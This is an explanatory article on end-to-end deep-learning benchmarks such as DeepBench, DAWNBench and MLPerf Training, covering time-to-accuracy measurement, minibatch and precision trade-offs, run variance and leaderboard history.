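# DAWNBench, MLPerf and other end-to-end deep-learning benchmarks: what they measure and how the results are used

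## Deep-learning speed and why it is hard to measure

Deep-learning benchmarks are standard tests of how fast computers train and run neural networks, the layered statistical models behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. An end-to-end benchmark times a whole job, such as training a network from scratch until it reaches a set accuracy. Earlier tests timed one arithmetic operation or counted the examples a machine processed per second. The two main end-to-end suites are DAWNBench and MLPerf. A Stanford group opened DAWNBench in 2017 to compare the time and cost of reaching a set accuracy. MLPerf began in 2018, and every competitor in its main division runs the same model.

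### Training, inference and the units of speed

A neural network passes data through a series of layers, each of which transforms its input using adjustable numbers called weights. Here, a model is a network with a particular arrangement of layers. Hardware researchers also call this arrangement a topology. Inference means running a finished model, for example to label a photograph. Training means searching for weights that make the labels correct.

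In *TBD*, a benchmark paper from the University of Toronto and Microsoft Research, Zhu, Akrout and colleagues (2018) describe training as a loop. In the forward pass, the model computes answers for some examples, much as in inference. A loss function measures how far those answers are from the correct ones. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would alter the loss. The software uses these gradients to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. Datasets are too large to go through before each adjustment, so every iteration uses a small random sample, called a minibatch. One full pass over the dataset is an epoch. ImageNet, the photograph collection that many early benchmarks used, has 1.28 million training images, so an epoch takes about 313 iterations with a minibatch of 4,096.

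A model can memorize its training examples and still fail on new ones, so engineers keep some data out of training and periodically test the model on it. A quality target is the accuracy (or, for many language models, the loss) that a run must reach on this held-out data for its training time to be valid.

Throughput is the number of examples a machine processes per second, and latency is the time between a query and its answer. Engineers care about throughput in training because no user is waiting for any single example. Latency also matters in inference, where a user often is waiting. Training and inference also use memory differently. In training, the machine must store each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass needs them, and Zhu and colleagues found that these took up 70 to 90% of memory in all their test models. In inference, the weights take up most of the memory.

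Most deep-learning work runs on accelerators, which are chips built or adapted for neural-network arithmetic, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. A system is the chips, memory, network and software together. Large systems usually divide each minibatch among many accelerators, which exchange their gradients before the next step. Precision is the number of bits the system uses to represent each number. In 2016, training normally used 32 bits. Reducing the number of bits, called quantization, means less data to move and more operations per second, but also coarser rounding.

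### What the first tests timed

The Chinese company Baidu released *DeepBench* (Narang, 2016), a test of single operations, in September 2016. It covered matrix multiplication, convolution (the sliding-filter operation central to image networks), recurrent layers for sequences such as speech, and the exchange of gradients between processors. The test used 32-bit arithmetic throughout and the chipmakers' own software libraries, on the reasoning that most users do.

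The results are good evidence against quoting one speed for a chip. NVIDIA's TitanX Pascal GPU reached 10.55 trillion operations per second on a convolution from a face-recognition network and 1.14 trillion on a recurrent layer from speech recognition, a ninefold difference. It was the fastest chip on four of the five matrix multiplications that Narang displayed, and Intel's Xeon Phi was fastest on the largest. DeepBench is useful to teams designing a processor because they can run the same operations in a hardware simulator before the chip exists. But Narang stated that DeepBench could not measure the time to train an entire model, and Baidu's *An update to DeepBench with a focus on deep learning inference* repeated this limitation when the company added operations for inference.

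The time a whole model takes is hard to estimate from the times of individual operations, because operations that look quick add up. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, profiled an image classifier on a GPU with a peak of 15.7 trillion 32-bit operations per second and measured 7.6 trillion. Much of the shortfall came from two simple steps, one that rescales numbers and one that sets negative numbers to zero. These steps need little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic, and DeepBench did not time them separately. Removing them from the network raised throughput by about 20%.

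*Fathom* (Adolf, Rama and colleagues, 2016) examined eight complete models, assembled at Harvard after a survey of 16 hardware papers found that nearly half had evaluated the same 2012 image network. In each model, some 5 to 15 types of operation accounted for over 90% of the running time, but the types differed between models. Matrix multiplication took 89% of the time in a speech recognizer and under 1% in a deep image classifier, where convolution and its gradients took nearly all of it. The balance also shifted with the hardware. When the team ran an Atari-playing model on eight processor threads instead of one, the weight-update step grew from almost nothing to around 7% of the time, because the heavy operations sped up and the update step did not. Fathom did not include preparing the input data, which a real training job has to do.

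TBD came out in 2018, after DAWNBench had opened, but its method is similar to Fathom's. It also has eight models, which Zhu and colleagues ran under three software frameworks, the toolkits researchers use to write networks. The ranking of the frameworks depended on the model. MXNet was generally faster than TensorFlow at image classification, but on a translation model TensorFlow processed 365 samples per second to MXNet's 229, partly because it used memory more efficiently and could fit a minibatch of 128, while MXNet could fit only 64.

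Since a full training run can last weeks, the TBD team sampled 50 to 1,000 iterations once the speed had settled. Nearly all iterations do the same work, so a short sample measures throughput accurately, but it doesn't show how many iterations training will take. The team also trained five of the models to the accuracy that other researchers had published to check that the code was sound, but did not use accuracy in the speed figures.

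### Why a faster step may not bring a faster result

Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) separates hardware performance, the time each iteration takes, from statistical performance, the number of iterations a model needs to reach a given accuracy. A faster chip improves the first and leaves the second alone. Many popular speed-ups improve the first at the expense of the second. Leaving aside pauses for testing, the relation is simple:

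time to train = (epochs needed × examples in the dataset) ÷ throughput

Larger minibatches are the clearest example of how throughput can overstate gains in training speed. They raise throughput by keeping accelerators busy and allowing more of them to share the work. But the gradient is only estimated from each minibatch, and beyond some size, more examples barely improve the estimate. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng et al., 2019) reports that ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, needed about 64 epochs to reach 74.9% accuracy with a minibatch of about 4,000 images (4K). At 16K it could need more than 80, which meant about 30% more computation. The number of weight updates fell from roughly 20,000 to a little over 6,000, so a minibatch four times as large cut the number of steps to about a third instead of a quarter. An owner of enough chips will still use the larger minibatch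 because training finishes sooner.

Coleman and colleagues measured the overstatement using official MLPerf entries from 2018. They compared one NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight GPUs, with entries that used many DGX-1s.

| Model and task | DGX-1 servers | Epochs needed | Throughput gain | Gain in time to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, translation | 1 → 24 | 2 → 6 | 10.9× | 3.6× |
| GNMT, translation | 1 → 32 | 3 → 5 | 10.9× | 6.5× |
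| ResNet, image classification | 1 → 80 | 63 → 82 | 28.2× | 21.6× |
| SSD, object detection | 1 → 8 | 49 → 55 | 4.6× | 4.1× |
| Mask R-CNN, object detection | 1 → 8 | 13 → 14 | 4.2× | 3.9× |

The extra epochs explain the whole difference between the last two columns, since 10.9 times two-sixths is 3.6. A buyer who judged by throughput would rate the two large translation systems as equal improvements, though one cut the training time almost twice as much as the other. The table also shows that throughput grew more slowly than the number of machines. Eighty servers gave 28 times the speed of one, and in the GNMT entry the processors spent 71% of each epoch on communication.

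Researchers still work on where the returns run out. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, restates a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 for the number of steps K and the amount of data D that a model needs to reach a fixed loss:

(K/K_min − 1)(D/D_min − 1) = 1

K_min is the fewest steps that could suffice, using a very large minibatch, and D_min is the least data that could suffice, using a very small one. The critical batch size is D_min/K_min. A run at that size needs twice the minimum of both, and larger minibatches save fewer and fewer steps while needing more and more data. One known flaw in the formula is that it implies a minibatch of one always needs the least data, whereas with the optimizer most language-model teams use, the best size grows with the length of the run. The critical batch size also changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited*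 (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured it on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo language models and found that it starts near zero, rises fast and levels off at around 4,096 documents. Enlarging the minibatch during training took 43% fewer steps than the original one-billion-parameter run and reached a slightly better loss. So the minibatch that suits a small system at the start of a run may be wrong for a large system, or for the same system later in the run.

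Lower numerical precision can speed up training but reduce the model's accuracy. Mattson and colleagues noted that the error curves of high- and low-precision training may separate only after tens of epochs, and that some number formats never reach the accuracy of the full-precision run. A benchmark that samples a thousand iterations will therefore measure the speedup but miss the drop in accuracy.

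The formats have since shrunk to 8 and even 4 bits, and the pattern has held. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained language models with NVIDIA's 4-bit format on up to a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). With every layer in 4 bits, training an eight-billion-parameter model with their best recipe seemed stable until past 300 billion tokens, then diverged. With the last 15% of the layers kept at 16 bits, the run finished with a training loss less than 1.2% above that of the 16-bit run. On a second, larger model, the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better early on.

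*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that outsiders can audit. The 16-bit version of the software was about 1.6 times slower than the 8-bit version, and the team chose 8 bits. After 400 billion tokens, the loss differed from that of a 16-bit comparison run by about 0.2 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). Whether 8 bits was faster depends on the target loss. According to a published curve that Schaipp quotes, unlimited further data would lower a model's loss by only about 0.12 nats from that point. The curve comes from other models, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the 8-bit run might never reach the 16-bit run's loss. One remedy is to switch to a higher precision late in the run. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), doing this for the last 18% of a 4-bit run closed the gap with an 8-bit baseline, but a benchmark that allows such switches also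 needs rules for how much of the run is spent at each precision.

Chance also makes training speed hard to measure. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and parallel hardware can add rounded numbers in a different order each run. The same code on the same system can therefore need a different number of epochs each time. For the Transformer on 24 servers, Coleman and colleagues found that an epoch took 56.2 ± 0.4 seconds, while reaching the target took 7.2 ± 2.1 epochs. Nearly all the uncertainty was in the number of epochs, which throughput tests ignore. When they reran DAWNBench entries, some did not always reach the required accuracy, and one reached it in only three of five runs.

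They still judged the measure usable, because the spread was under 14% of the average for most entries and a system twice as fast as another stands out clearly. To reduce the effect of this variation, according to *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, has each test repeated a set number of times, drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest. This leaves an error of very roughly ±2.5% for image tests and ±5% for others. Mattson (2020) told a conference that time to train varies more with larger minibatches, so the largest systems are likely to be affected most.

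### What to hold fixed

Computer makers had argued over speed claims long before this, and in 1988 they founded two bodies to settle them. A handful of workstation vendors set up SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, whose first suite replaced vague counts of instructions per second (Reilly, 1995, *SPEC Discusses the History & Reasoning Behind SPEC95*). That August, eight companies formed the TPC, the Transaction Processing Performance Council. According to the TPC's published history, database vendors had been quoting results on a banking test called DebitCredit after quietly deleting some of its key requirements. The council's tests kept a price/performance figure from DebitCredit and came to require full disclosure of how a vendor got its result and an independent audit, two principles that the TPC credits to the database researcher Jim Gray.

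Those habits transfer well to deep learning, but the tests do not, because a conventional program usually has one correct output and a trained network has many acceptable ones. Even "the same model" needs defining. Mattson and colleagues note that the Caffe framework multiplies each gradient by the learning rate (the size of the adjustment) before adding it to a running total, whereas PyTorch and TensorFlow multiply the total. The two methods give the same result only while the learning rate stays constant, and most training recipes change it.

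A benchmark's designers must decide which of these things every entrant has to share. If the rules fix everything down to the minibatch size and the number format, the results are easy to compare, but a system with a thousand chips has to use settings that suit eight, and a chip designed for low precision cannot use it. *QuTiBench* (Blott, Halder and colleagues, 2019) objects to speed tests on these grounds. It argues that different hardware favours different forms of the computation, so entrants need room to change the algorithm, with accuracy as the check on their changes. If the rules fix only the dataset and the quality target, entrants have that room, but a team may win with a better model on a slower machine, and a buyer will struggle to tell from the result which machine is faster.

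## DAWNBench, from 2017: time and cost to reach a set accuracy

DAWNBench's organizers set the datasets and the target accuracy, and let entrants choose the model, training method, software and hardware. The Stanford group announced the contest in November 2017 and ended its first competition on 20 April 2018. It reopened the leaderboards that July and closed them permanently in March 2020.

### The rules

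Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues, in *DAWNBench*, set out three datasets, each with a target.

| Dataset | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Sort photographs into 1,000 classes | 93% top-5 accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 | Sort 32-by-32-pixel images into 10 classes | 94% accuracy |
| SQuAD | Answer questions about a passage of text | F1 score of 75 |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the right class is among the model's five best guesses. The F1 score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in a human answer, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

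Each dataset had four leaderboards. Training time was the wall-clock time to reach the target on held-out data, and training cost was the price in dollars of doing so on rented cloud machines. Inference latency was the average time a model that met the target took to handle one image or question, and inference cost was the price of handling 10,000 of them. Teams did not have to enter all four. Google's fastest ImageNet entry has no listed cost because the public could not rent the machine.

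Cloud companies also rent out idle machines at discounted "spot" prices. The organizers barred spot prices because they fluctuate. Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, objected that they were fairly stable in practice, and that his team had paid about a third of the $72.40 shown on the leaderboard.

Stanford DAWN's *Introducing DAWNBench* explains why the benchmark times the whole job. One published technique made training 3.1 times faster on a small dataset of handwritten digits, and 8-bit arithmetic made it 3 times faster on the same data. Only running the combination to the end could show whether the two together would give a 9.3-fold gain, whether that gain would carry over to ImageNet, and what would happen to the accuracy.

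In a small experiment of their own, Coleman and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 on one NVIDIA P100 GPU, using minibatches of 32, 256 and 2,048 images. The network learned the most per epoch with the smallest minibatch, while the largest gave the highest throughput but a less accurate model. The best compromise was a minibatch of 256, with which the network reached 93.38% accuracy, 0.43 percentage points below the best result with 32, in a little over half the time.

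Entrants had to describe their system and report the accuracy after every epoch. Publishing code was optional, but every image classification team did so, which later allowed the organizers to rerun the entries. Google and Intel helped fund the Stanford project, according to Stanford DAWN's *An End-to-End Deep Learning Benchmark and Competition*, and both won places on its leaderboards. The open code is some protection against favouritism, since anyone with the same hardware could check a result.

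### How the ImageNet time fell

The organizers' starting entries for ImageNet took 10 days, 10 hours and 42 minutes, and cost $1,112.64 in cloud time. The table shows some of the leading later entries from the April 2018 leaderboard and the final leaderboard in Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*.

| Date | Team | Hardware | Model | Time to 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Intel | 128 servers, no accelerators | ResNet-50 | 3 h 25 min 55 s |
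| April 2018 | fast.ai | 8 V100 GPUs | ResNet-50 | 2 h 57 min 28 s |
| April 2018 | Google | Quarter of a TPUv2 Pod | AmoebaNet-D | 1 h 6 min 32 s |
| April 2018 | Google | Half of a TPUv2 Pod | ResNet-50 | 30 min 43 s |
| September 2018 | fast.ai and DIUx | 128 V100 GPUs | ResNet-50 | 18 min 6 s |
| December 2018 | Huawei | 128 V100 GPUs | ResNet-50 | 9 min 22 s |
| May 2019 | Huawei | 128 V100 GPUs, InfiniBand network | ResNet-50 | 2 min 43 s |
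| March 2020 | Alibaba | 16 cloud machines | ResNet-50 | 2 min 38 s |

A TPU Pod is Google's cluster of TPUs, fast.ai is a non-profit teaching and research group, and DIUx was an innovation unit of the US Defense Department. Accounts of the contest often put Google's April time at under 30 minutes. *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018), a copy of the organizers' announcement, gives the time as about 30 minutes if the system saved checkpoints during the run and 24 minutes if it did not.

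Three entries in the table used the same chips, 128 V100s, and the last was 6.7 times as fast as the first. The faster network, the software and the training recipe must all have helped, but the leaderboard gives no way to tell how much each contributed.

Fast.ai described its methods in the most detail. Its main technique was progressive resizing, or training on small images first and larger ones later. Convolution works on images of any size, so training can switch image sizes partway through if the network's final layers allow it. Halving the height and width leaves a quarter of the pixels and requires roughly a quarter of the computation. Howard started at 128 by 128 pixels instead of the usual 224 by 224 and finished at 288 by 288. The small images were enough for the network to learn rough distinctions, and the large ones at the end raised its final accuracy.

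The team also trained in half precision (16-bit numbers) because the V100 has Tensor Cores, units that multiply 16-bit matrices very quickly. Switching to 16 bits without other changes stops many networks from learning, since the smallest gradients round to zero. The usual remedy is loss scaling, which means multiplying the loss by a constant before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by the same constant afterwards.

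For the 18-minute run, fast.ai and DIUx spread larger minibatches over 16 machines and raised the learning rate gradually at the start. They saved another couple of epochs by exempting some layers from weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. They also changed how they tested the model. Most ImageNet photographs are rectangular, and the normal practice is to classify only the central square. Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, reports that classifying the whole rectangle cut the time to reach 93% accuracy by 23%. The same network scored higher, so training could stop earlier without the GPUs running any faster.

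Google also tried a new model, AmoebaNet-D, which came out of an automated search over network designs. On a single TPU machine it reached the target for $49.30, compared with $58.53 for ResNet-50, but it scaled less well. Going from a sixteenth of a pod to a quarter, with four times the chips, made AmoebaNet-D only 1.8 times as fast. Stanford DAWN found that ResNet-50 could use a minibatch twice as large and still reach the target, so it could make use of more TPUs, which explains why the older model won on half a pod. Because the better model depended on the size of the machine, a rule that fixed either one would have suited some systems more than others.

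On CIFAR-10, fast.ai's students used a schedule called super-convergence, in which the learning rate climbs to unusually high values while momentum (the weight given to earlier gradients) falls. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 94% accuracy in about 15 minutes, and a smaller ResNet-18 in about 10. Both models left eight GPUs underused, so the team widened the layers of a 34-layer network to keep the GPUs busier, and it reached 94% in 2 minutes 54 seconds. The same schedule failed on ImageNet because the very high learning rates left the network short of the 93% target, a failure that a throughput test or a lower target would not have revealed.

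Some gains came from simply updating the software. With the same model and the same type of TPU machine, Google's training time fell from 12 hours 26 minutes to 8 hours 53 minutes when it moved from TensorFlow 1.7 to 1.8.

The press covered the contest as a story of small teams beating big companies. Matei Zaharia, one of the organizers, told The Verge that the cost figures showed whether a smaller group needed "Google-level infrastructure to compete". Small groups clearly didn't need it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet in April, Google's half pod was almost six times as fast as fast.ai's single machine. By September, fast.ai and DIUx had narrowly beaten the half pod's time with four rented machines, which had 32 GPUs in total.

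### Epochs and time per epoch

In the 2018 MLPerf entries described earlier, extra epochs offset part of the gain in throughput. For ResNet, throughput rose 28.2-fold, but the number of epochs rose from 63 to 82. Dividing 28.2 by 82/63 gives about 21.7, close to the measured speedup of 21.6.

The fast.ai entries both raised throughput and cut the number of epochs. According to the slides *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses*, the recipe needed about 33 epochs where 100 was typical, and the best single-machine implementation had about five times the throughput of the "official" one. Throughput also varied during the run because of progressive resizing, from 17,000 images per second on the smallest images to 5,800 on the middle size and 3,300 on the largest. An epoch of 1.28 million images therefore took about 75 seconds early on, 220 seconds in the middle and 390 seconds near the end. A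 short sample like those used in TBD could give an estimate five times too high or too low, depending on when it was taken, whereas the wall-clock time to 93% accuracy covers the whole run and needs no correction.

Adding machines brought diminishing returns. The fast.ai and DIUx team also entered ImageNet runs that used fewer cloud machines of the same kind. Four machines took 29 minutes 43 seconds and eight took 18 minutes 53 seconds. Sixteen took 18 minutes 6 seconds, so the last eight machines saved 47 seconds. The sixteen-machine entry used an older version of PyTorch, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it.

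Alibaba's March 2020 entries make a cleaner comparison because they used the same model, software and type of machine. One machine reached 93% accuracy in 21 minutes 38 seconds for $7.43, and sixteen machines reached it in 2 minutes 38 seconds for $14.42. Sixteen times the hardware made training only 8.2 times faster, so the cost nearly doubled. The cheapest and fastest systems were different even for one team using one model, which is a good reason to have separate leaderboards for time and cost.

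### Testing the measure

Each entry in the first competition reported one time, so a team could in principle have trained many times and submitted its fastest run. To see how much luck could have affected the results, the organizers, Coleman and colleagues, later reran the leading ImageNet entries that they could reproduce on public clouds, five times each (four for the half pod). Spread here is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the run times as a percentage of their average.

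| Entry | Spread in time to train | Runs that reached 93% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 8 GPUs | 5.3% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, 32 GPUs | 11.2% | 60% |
| ResNet-50, 64 GPUs | 9.2% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, 128 GPUs | 12.2% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, one TPU | 4.5% | 100% |
| AmoebaNet-D, one TPU | 2.3% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, half of a TPU Pod | 2.5% | 100% |

All the GPU entries in the table came from fast.ai and used progressive resizing, which the organizers suspected of making training less reliable. The TPU entries used more conventional recipes and varied less. Nobody ran the GPU entries without resizing, so the effect of the hardware can't be separated from that of the method here either. Five runs is also a small sample. A recipe that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed in all five runs nearly one time in four.

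The official MLPerf results had a similar spread, generally under 7%. This much variation makes some of the leaderboard's rankings unreliable. Alibaba's final ImageNet record beat Huawei's by five seconds, or 3%. The organizers reran neither entry because they analysed only those from before February 2019. If the two entries' times varied as much as the earlier ones, they were effectively tied.

Teams also tuned their training recipes to finish just above the 93% accuracy threshold. Stanford DAWN's full ImageNet list gives 93.03% for Google's half-pod entry, 93.05% for Alibaba's single machine and 93.02% for one of the fast.ai and DIUx runs. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so these entries passed by 10 to 25 images.

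The choice of accuracy threshold is important because entrants race to reach it. Stanford DAWN trained ResNet models with accelerated schedules designed to reach 91% or 92% as fast as possible. The models reached those targets quickly, but tuning for a low target can prevent a model from ever reaching a higher one. If the organizers had set the target at 91%, entrants would have had good reason to use training recipes that wouldn't work for anyone who needed 93%.

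The teams may also have tuned their training recipes on the same images used to test whether a model had reached the target accuracy. If so, the models might fit those images too closely and do worse on others. To check, Coleman and colleagues collected 2,864 new photographs from Flickr. They searched for the keywords attached to each ImageNet class, had a person check whether the top five results belonged to the class, and used only pictures posted after the start of 2014 to avoid overlap with ImageNet. The set covered 886 of the 1,000 classes.

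On these photographs, an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 got 92.2% top-5 accuracy. The DAWNBench entries ranged from 91.3% to 92.6%, above the 89.5% of a much smaller ResNet-18. The organizers concluded that models trained for speed generalize nearly as well as others. That seems right, though all four entries that used progressive resizing scored 0.3 to 0.9 points below the pretrained model. Chance alone can move a score by about a point on a set of this size, so the test was too small to show whether that gap is real.

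They also retrained only the last layer of one of the fast ImageNet models for new tasks. It did about as well as a standard model at telling cats from dogs and identifying butterflies, but 1.87% worse on a harder set of 200 bird species. This is probably the most relevant of these results for someone who wants a general-purpose image model to adapt later.

### Idle hardware

The entries were fast for their time but left much of the hardware idle, partly because it was waiting for the network. In the ResNet-50 entry on GPUs, communication took about 18% of an epoch when training ran on one server and 53% when it ran on several. *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses* gives a better figure for the 16-machine run, 85% efficiency, with 40 milliseconds of synchronization for every 320 of computing. The two measurements may come from different parts of the run, since small images require less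 computing between exchanges.

Communication still took much of the training time on better networks. Among the MLPerf entries on companies' own clusters, it took between 26% and 71% of each epoch, and the 71% was on a fast InfiniBand network. When the organizers ran MLPerf entries over Amazon's slower network, communication's share reached 77% for one object-detection model. The number of machines also mattered. Communication took 65% of ResNet-50's training time on 80 DGX-1 servers and 26% on 16 of the larger DGX-2H servers.

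Individual chips also ran far below their peak speed. A V100's Tensor Cores can in theory do 125 trillion half-precision operations per second, but when Coleman and colleagues profiled fast.ai's half-precision ResNet-50, about 85% of the time went to operations that did not use the Tensor Cores. Stanford DAWN put the best TPU entries at 45% of peak for ResNet-50 and 31% for AmoebaNet-D, while some GPU entries ran at as little as a tenth of their peak.

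The cause was mostly memory traffic, as in the profile described earlier. For example, one step may rescale a layer's outputs and the next may set the negative ones to zero. If the steps run separately, the first writes every number to memory and the second reads it back. A compiler can fuse them without changing the mathematics, so that each number stays on the chip between steps. Much of the speed-up still available in 2018 was of this kind, and it improves a time-to-accuracy result just as a better chip does.

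### Why hardware was hard to compare

DAWNBench's flexible rules led to real advances, such as progressive resizing, which a contest with a fixed image size would not have allowed. They also meant that an entry's rank did not depend on its machine alone. Mattson and colleagues gave this as DAWNBench's weakness when they explained the design of MLPerf, because it made hardware and software platforms difficult to compare fairly.

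Stanford DAWN's leaderboards show how much a result could depend on the team rather than the hardware. In January 2018 one entry trained ResNet-50 on a rented Amazon machine with eight V100s for $358.22. In April fast.ai did it on the same type of machine for $72.40. The hourly rate was the same, so the training time had fallen almost fivefold in three months. Any smaller difference between two chips could simply mean that one had the better team.

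Intel's 128 servers took 16% longer than fast.ai's single machine, and Howard emphasized this comparison. But fast.ai used progressive resizing, and nobody tested how fast Intel's servers would have been with the same training method. On SQuAD, Google's QANet model took 45 minutes 56 seconds on a TPU. A year later, a Cornell-led team trained a different model, FastFusionNet, in 18 minutes 46 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Because the models differed, a buyer could not tell from these times which chip was faster.

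Inference had the same difficulty. The organizers' best starting entry classified an ImageNet photograph in 22.27 milliseconds with a 152-layer ResNet. Intel reduced this to 9.96 milliseconds with a 50-layer network, and by March 2020 Alibaba had reached 0.0739 milliseconds with a 26-layer network. Alibaba's chip division was a partner in that entry, so the speedup came from new hardware and software as well as a smaller network, and outsiders cannot work out how much each contributed. Inference had meanwhile become so cheap that the two leading ImageNet entries for cost were listed at $0.00 for 10,000 images.

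The results do show the effect of hardware where one team ran the same model on several machines. One team's SQuAD model, DrQA, took 27 minutes on an NVIDIA RTX 2080, 50 on a T4 and 57 on a P4, all with the same version of PyTorch. The P4 was the slowest but the cheapest, at $0.57 against $0.76 for the T4. Such comparisons are useful, but which ones were available depended on what teams happened to try.

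Requiring all entrants to use the same model would, by itself, have changed little in ImageNet training. The five fastest and five cheapest entries on the final leaderboard all used ResNet-50. They differed in the image sizes, the learning-rate schedule, the number format, the software and the network. On CIFAR-10, SQuAD and inference, entrants did gain a great deal by changing the model. A benchmark meant to compare hardware would have to standardize both the model and much of the training procedure.

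The free rules suited a different reader, one who had the same task, wanted the best known way to do it and could copy the winner's code. In their slides, though, the entrants describe the 18-minute schedule as specific to ImageNet and say the real goal is to train any network in five minutes. The run itself cost about $40, but the entrants also mention $100,000 of Amazon credits spent on tuning. DAWNBench counted the cost of the final run but not the tuning, so its figures are a fair guide to the cost of repeating a known job but a poor guide to the cost of training something new.

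### The end of the contest

When the organizers reopened the leaderboards in July 2018, they kept the tasks and targets and reviewed only entries that would place in the top five of a leaderboard, according to Stanford DAWN's *Announcing Rolling Submissions for DAWNBench* (2018). The announcement also referred people who wanted a more comprehensive benchmark to MLPerf, which the organizers had helped to found. They had intended to add translation and object detection to DAWNBench, but those tasks went into MLPerf instead, and DAWNBench kept its original three datasets until it ended.

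DAWNBench stopped taking entries on 27 March 2020. Stanford DAWN explained in *Ending Rolling Submissions for DAWNBench* that it wanted to consolidate benchmarking in one place now that MLPerf had working suites for both training and inference. By then, more than 60 organizations supported MLPerf, and 14 of them had submitted 595 results to its first inference round.

The CIFAR-10 target of 94% accuracy remained in use after the contest ended. The last DAWNBench record was 10 seconds on eight V100s. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, reduced the time to 3.29 seconds on one NVIDIA A100. Jordan also tightened the rule by requiring an average accuracy of at least 94% over repeated runs, instead of accepting a single lucky run.

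## MLPerf Training, from 2018: the same model on every system

MLPerf kept DAWNBench's measure, the time to reach a set accuracy, but in its main division every entrant trains the same model. Several DAWNBench organizers helped design MLPerf, and they knew from their own leaderboards how hard it was to tell whether a faster time came from the machine or the training recipe. Because the models are fixed, a result applies directly only to the models on MLPerf's list, a limitation that critics began to object to in 2019.

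### The founders and what they borrowed

According to MLCommons' *History*, engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley first met in February 2018. Most of the groups had already built a benchmark. A later MLPerf presentation lists Baidu's DeepBench, Harvard's Fathom, Stanford's DAWNBench and Google's tests of its TensorFlow framework. *A Benchmark for Machine Learning from an Academic/Industry Cooperative* (Goyal, Narang and colleagues, 2018) lists contributors including Coleman and Zaharia from DAWNBench and David Patterson of Berkeley, who wrote a well-known textbook on computer architecture.

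The group launched the suite on 2 May 2018. In the launch announcement, the founders said they took the idea of a suite of programs from SPEC, the coverage of software that companies actually use from DeepBench, and time to accuracy from DAWNBench. They took the two divisions from SORT, a data-sorting contest with one division for comparing systems and another for new ideas.

AMD, Baidu, Google, Intel and two chip startups, SambaNova and Wave Computing, backed the launch. NVIDIA was not named then, but it had joined by December 2018, when the group published its first results. That round, v0.5, covered hardware from Google, Intel and NVIDIA, and the announcement hosted by MLCommons described it as an "alpha" release. The MLPerf community founded MLCommons, an engineering consortium, in December 2020 to run MLPerf and related projects. A working group of its members writes the training rules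 and aims for two rounds a year. MLCommons (2026) published the Training v6.0 results on 16 June 2026.

### The seven tests

The first round had seven tests.

| Task | Dataset | Model | Quality target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | ImageNet | ResNet-50 v1.5 | 74.9% top-1 accuracy |
| Object detection, light | COCO 2017 | SSD with ResNet-34 | 21.2 mAP |
| Object detection and outlining, heavy | COCO 2017 | Mask R-CNN | 37.7 AP for boxes, 33.9 for outlines |
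| Translation, recurrent | WMT16 English–German | GNMT | 21.8 BLEU |
| Translation, non-recurrent | WMT17 English–German | Transformer | 25.0 BLEU |
| Recommendation | MovieLens-20M | NCF | 0.635 HR@10 |
| Playing Go | Games the model plays on a 9×9 board | MiniGo | 40% of professional moves predicted |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's first guess is correct. Average precision (AP, or mAP when averaged over classes) is higher when a detector finds more of the objects in a picture with fewer false alarms. BLEU measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human translation, and HR@10 is the share of cases in which an item the user chose is among the model's top ten suggestions.

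Mattson and colleagues took advice from the organizations supporting MLPerf and chose tasks that mattered to companies and researchers and that used computers in different ways. They stopped at seven to keep entry affordable. They included GNMT for variety, although it translates less well than Transformer, because it was the only recurrent network in the suite and stood in for speech and other sequence models. MiniGo is the only benchmark that generates its own training data, which it does by playing against itself. In May 2018, SIGARCH's *MLPerf* (2018) also announced tests of speech recognition and sentiment analysis, but both were dropped before the first competition, v0.5.

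Recommendation was the weakest choice of task. Companies' own recommendation datasets are far larger than public ones, and the dataset used in the test, MovieLens-20M, was small enough to fit entirely in memory. A system could therefore do well without the fast access to large tables that a real recommender needs.

Mattson and colleagues knew of at least five variants of ResNet-50, which made earlier speed claims hard to compare even when they all named the same model. MLPerf uses version 1.5, which specifies details such as which convolution in a block shrinks the image. MLPerf also specifies the starting weights, the optimizer (the formula that turns gradients into weight changes) and how the software crops and alters the training images.

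The targets are close to the best published results, though some are slightly lower so that every software framework can reach them reliably. Lower targets would have made entries cheaper but training times less repeatable, because in five runs of ResNet-50 with the same settings, accuracy fluctuated much more in the first 30 epochs than later.

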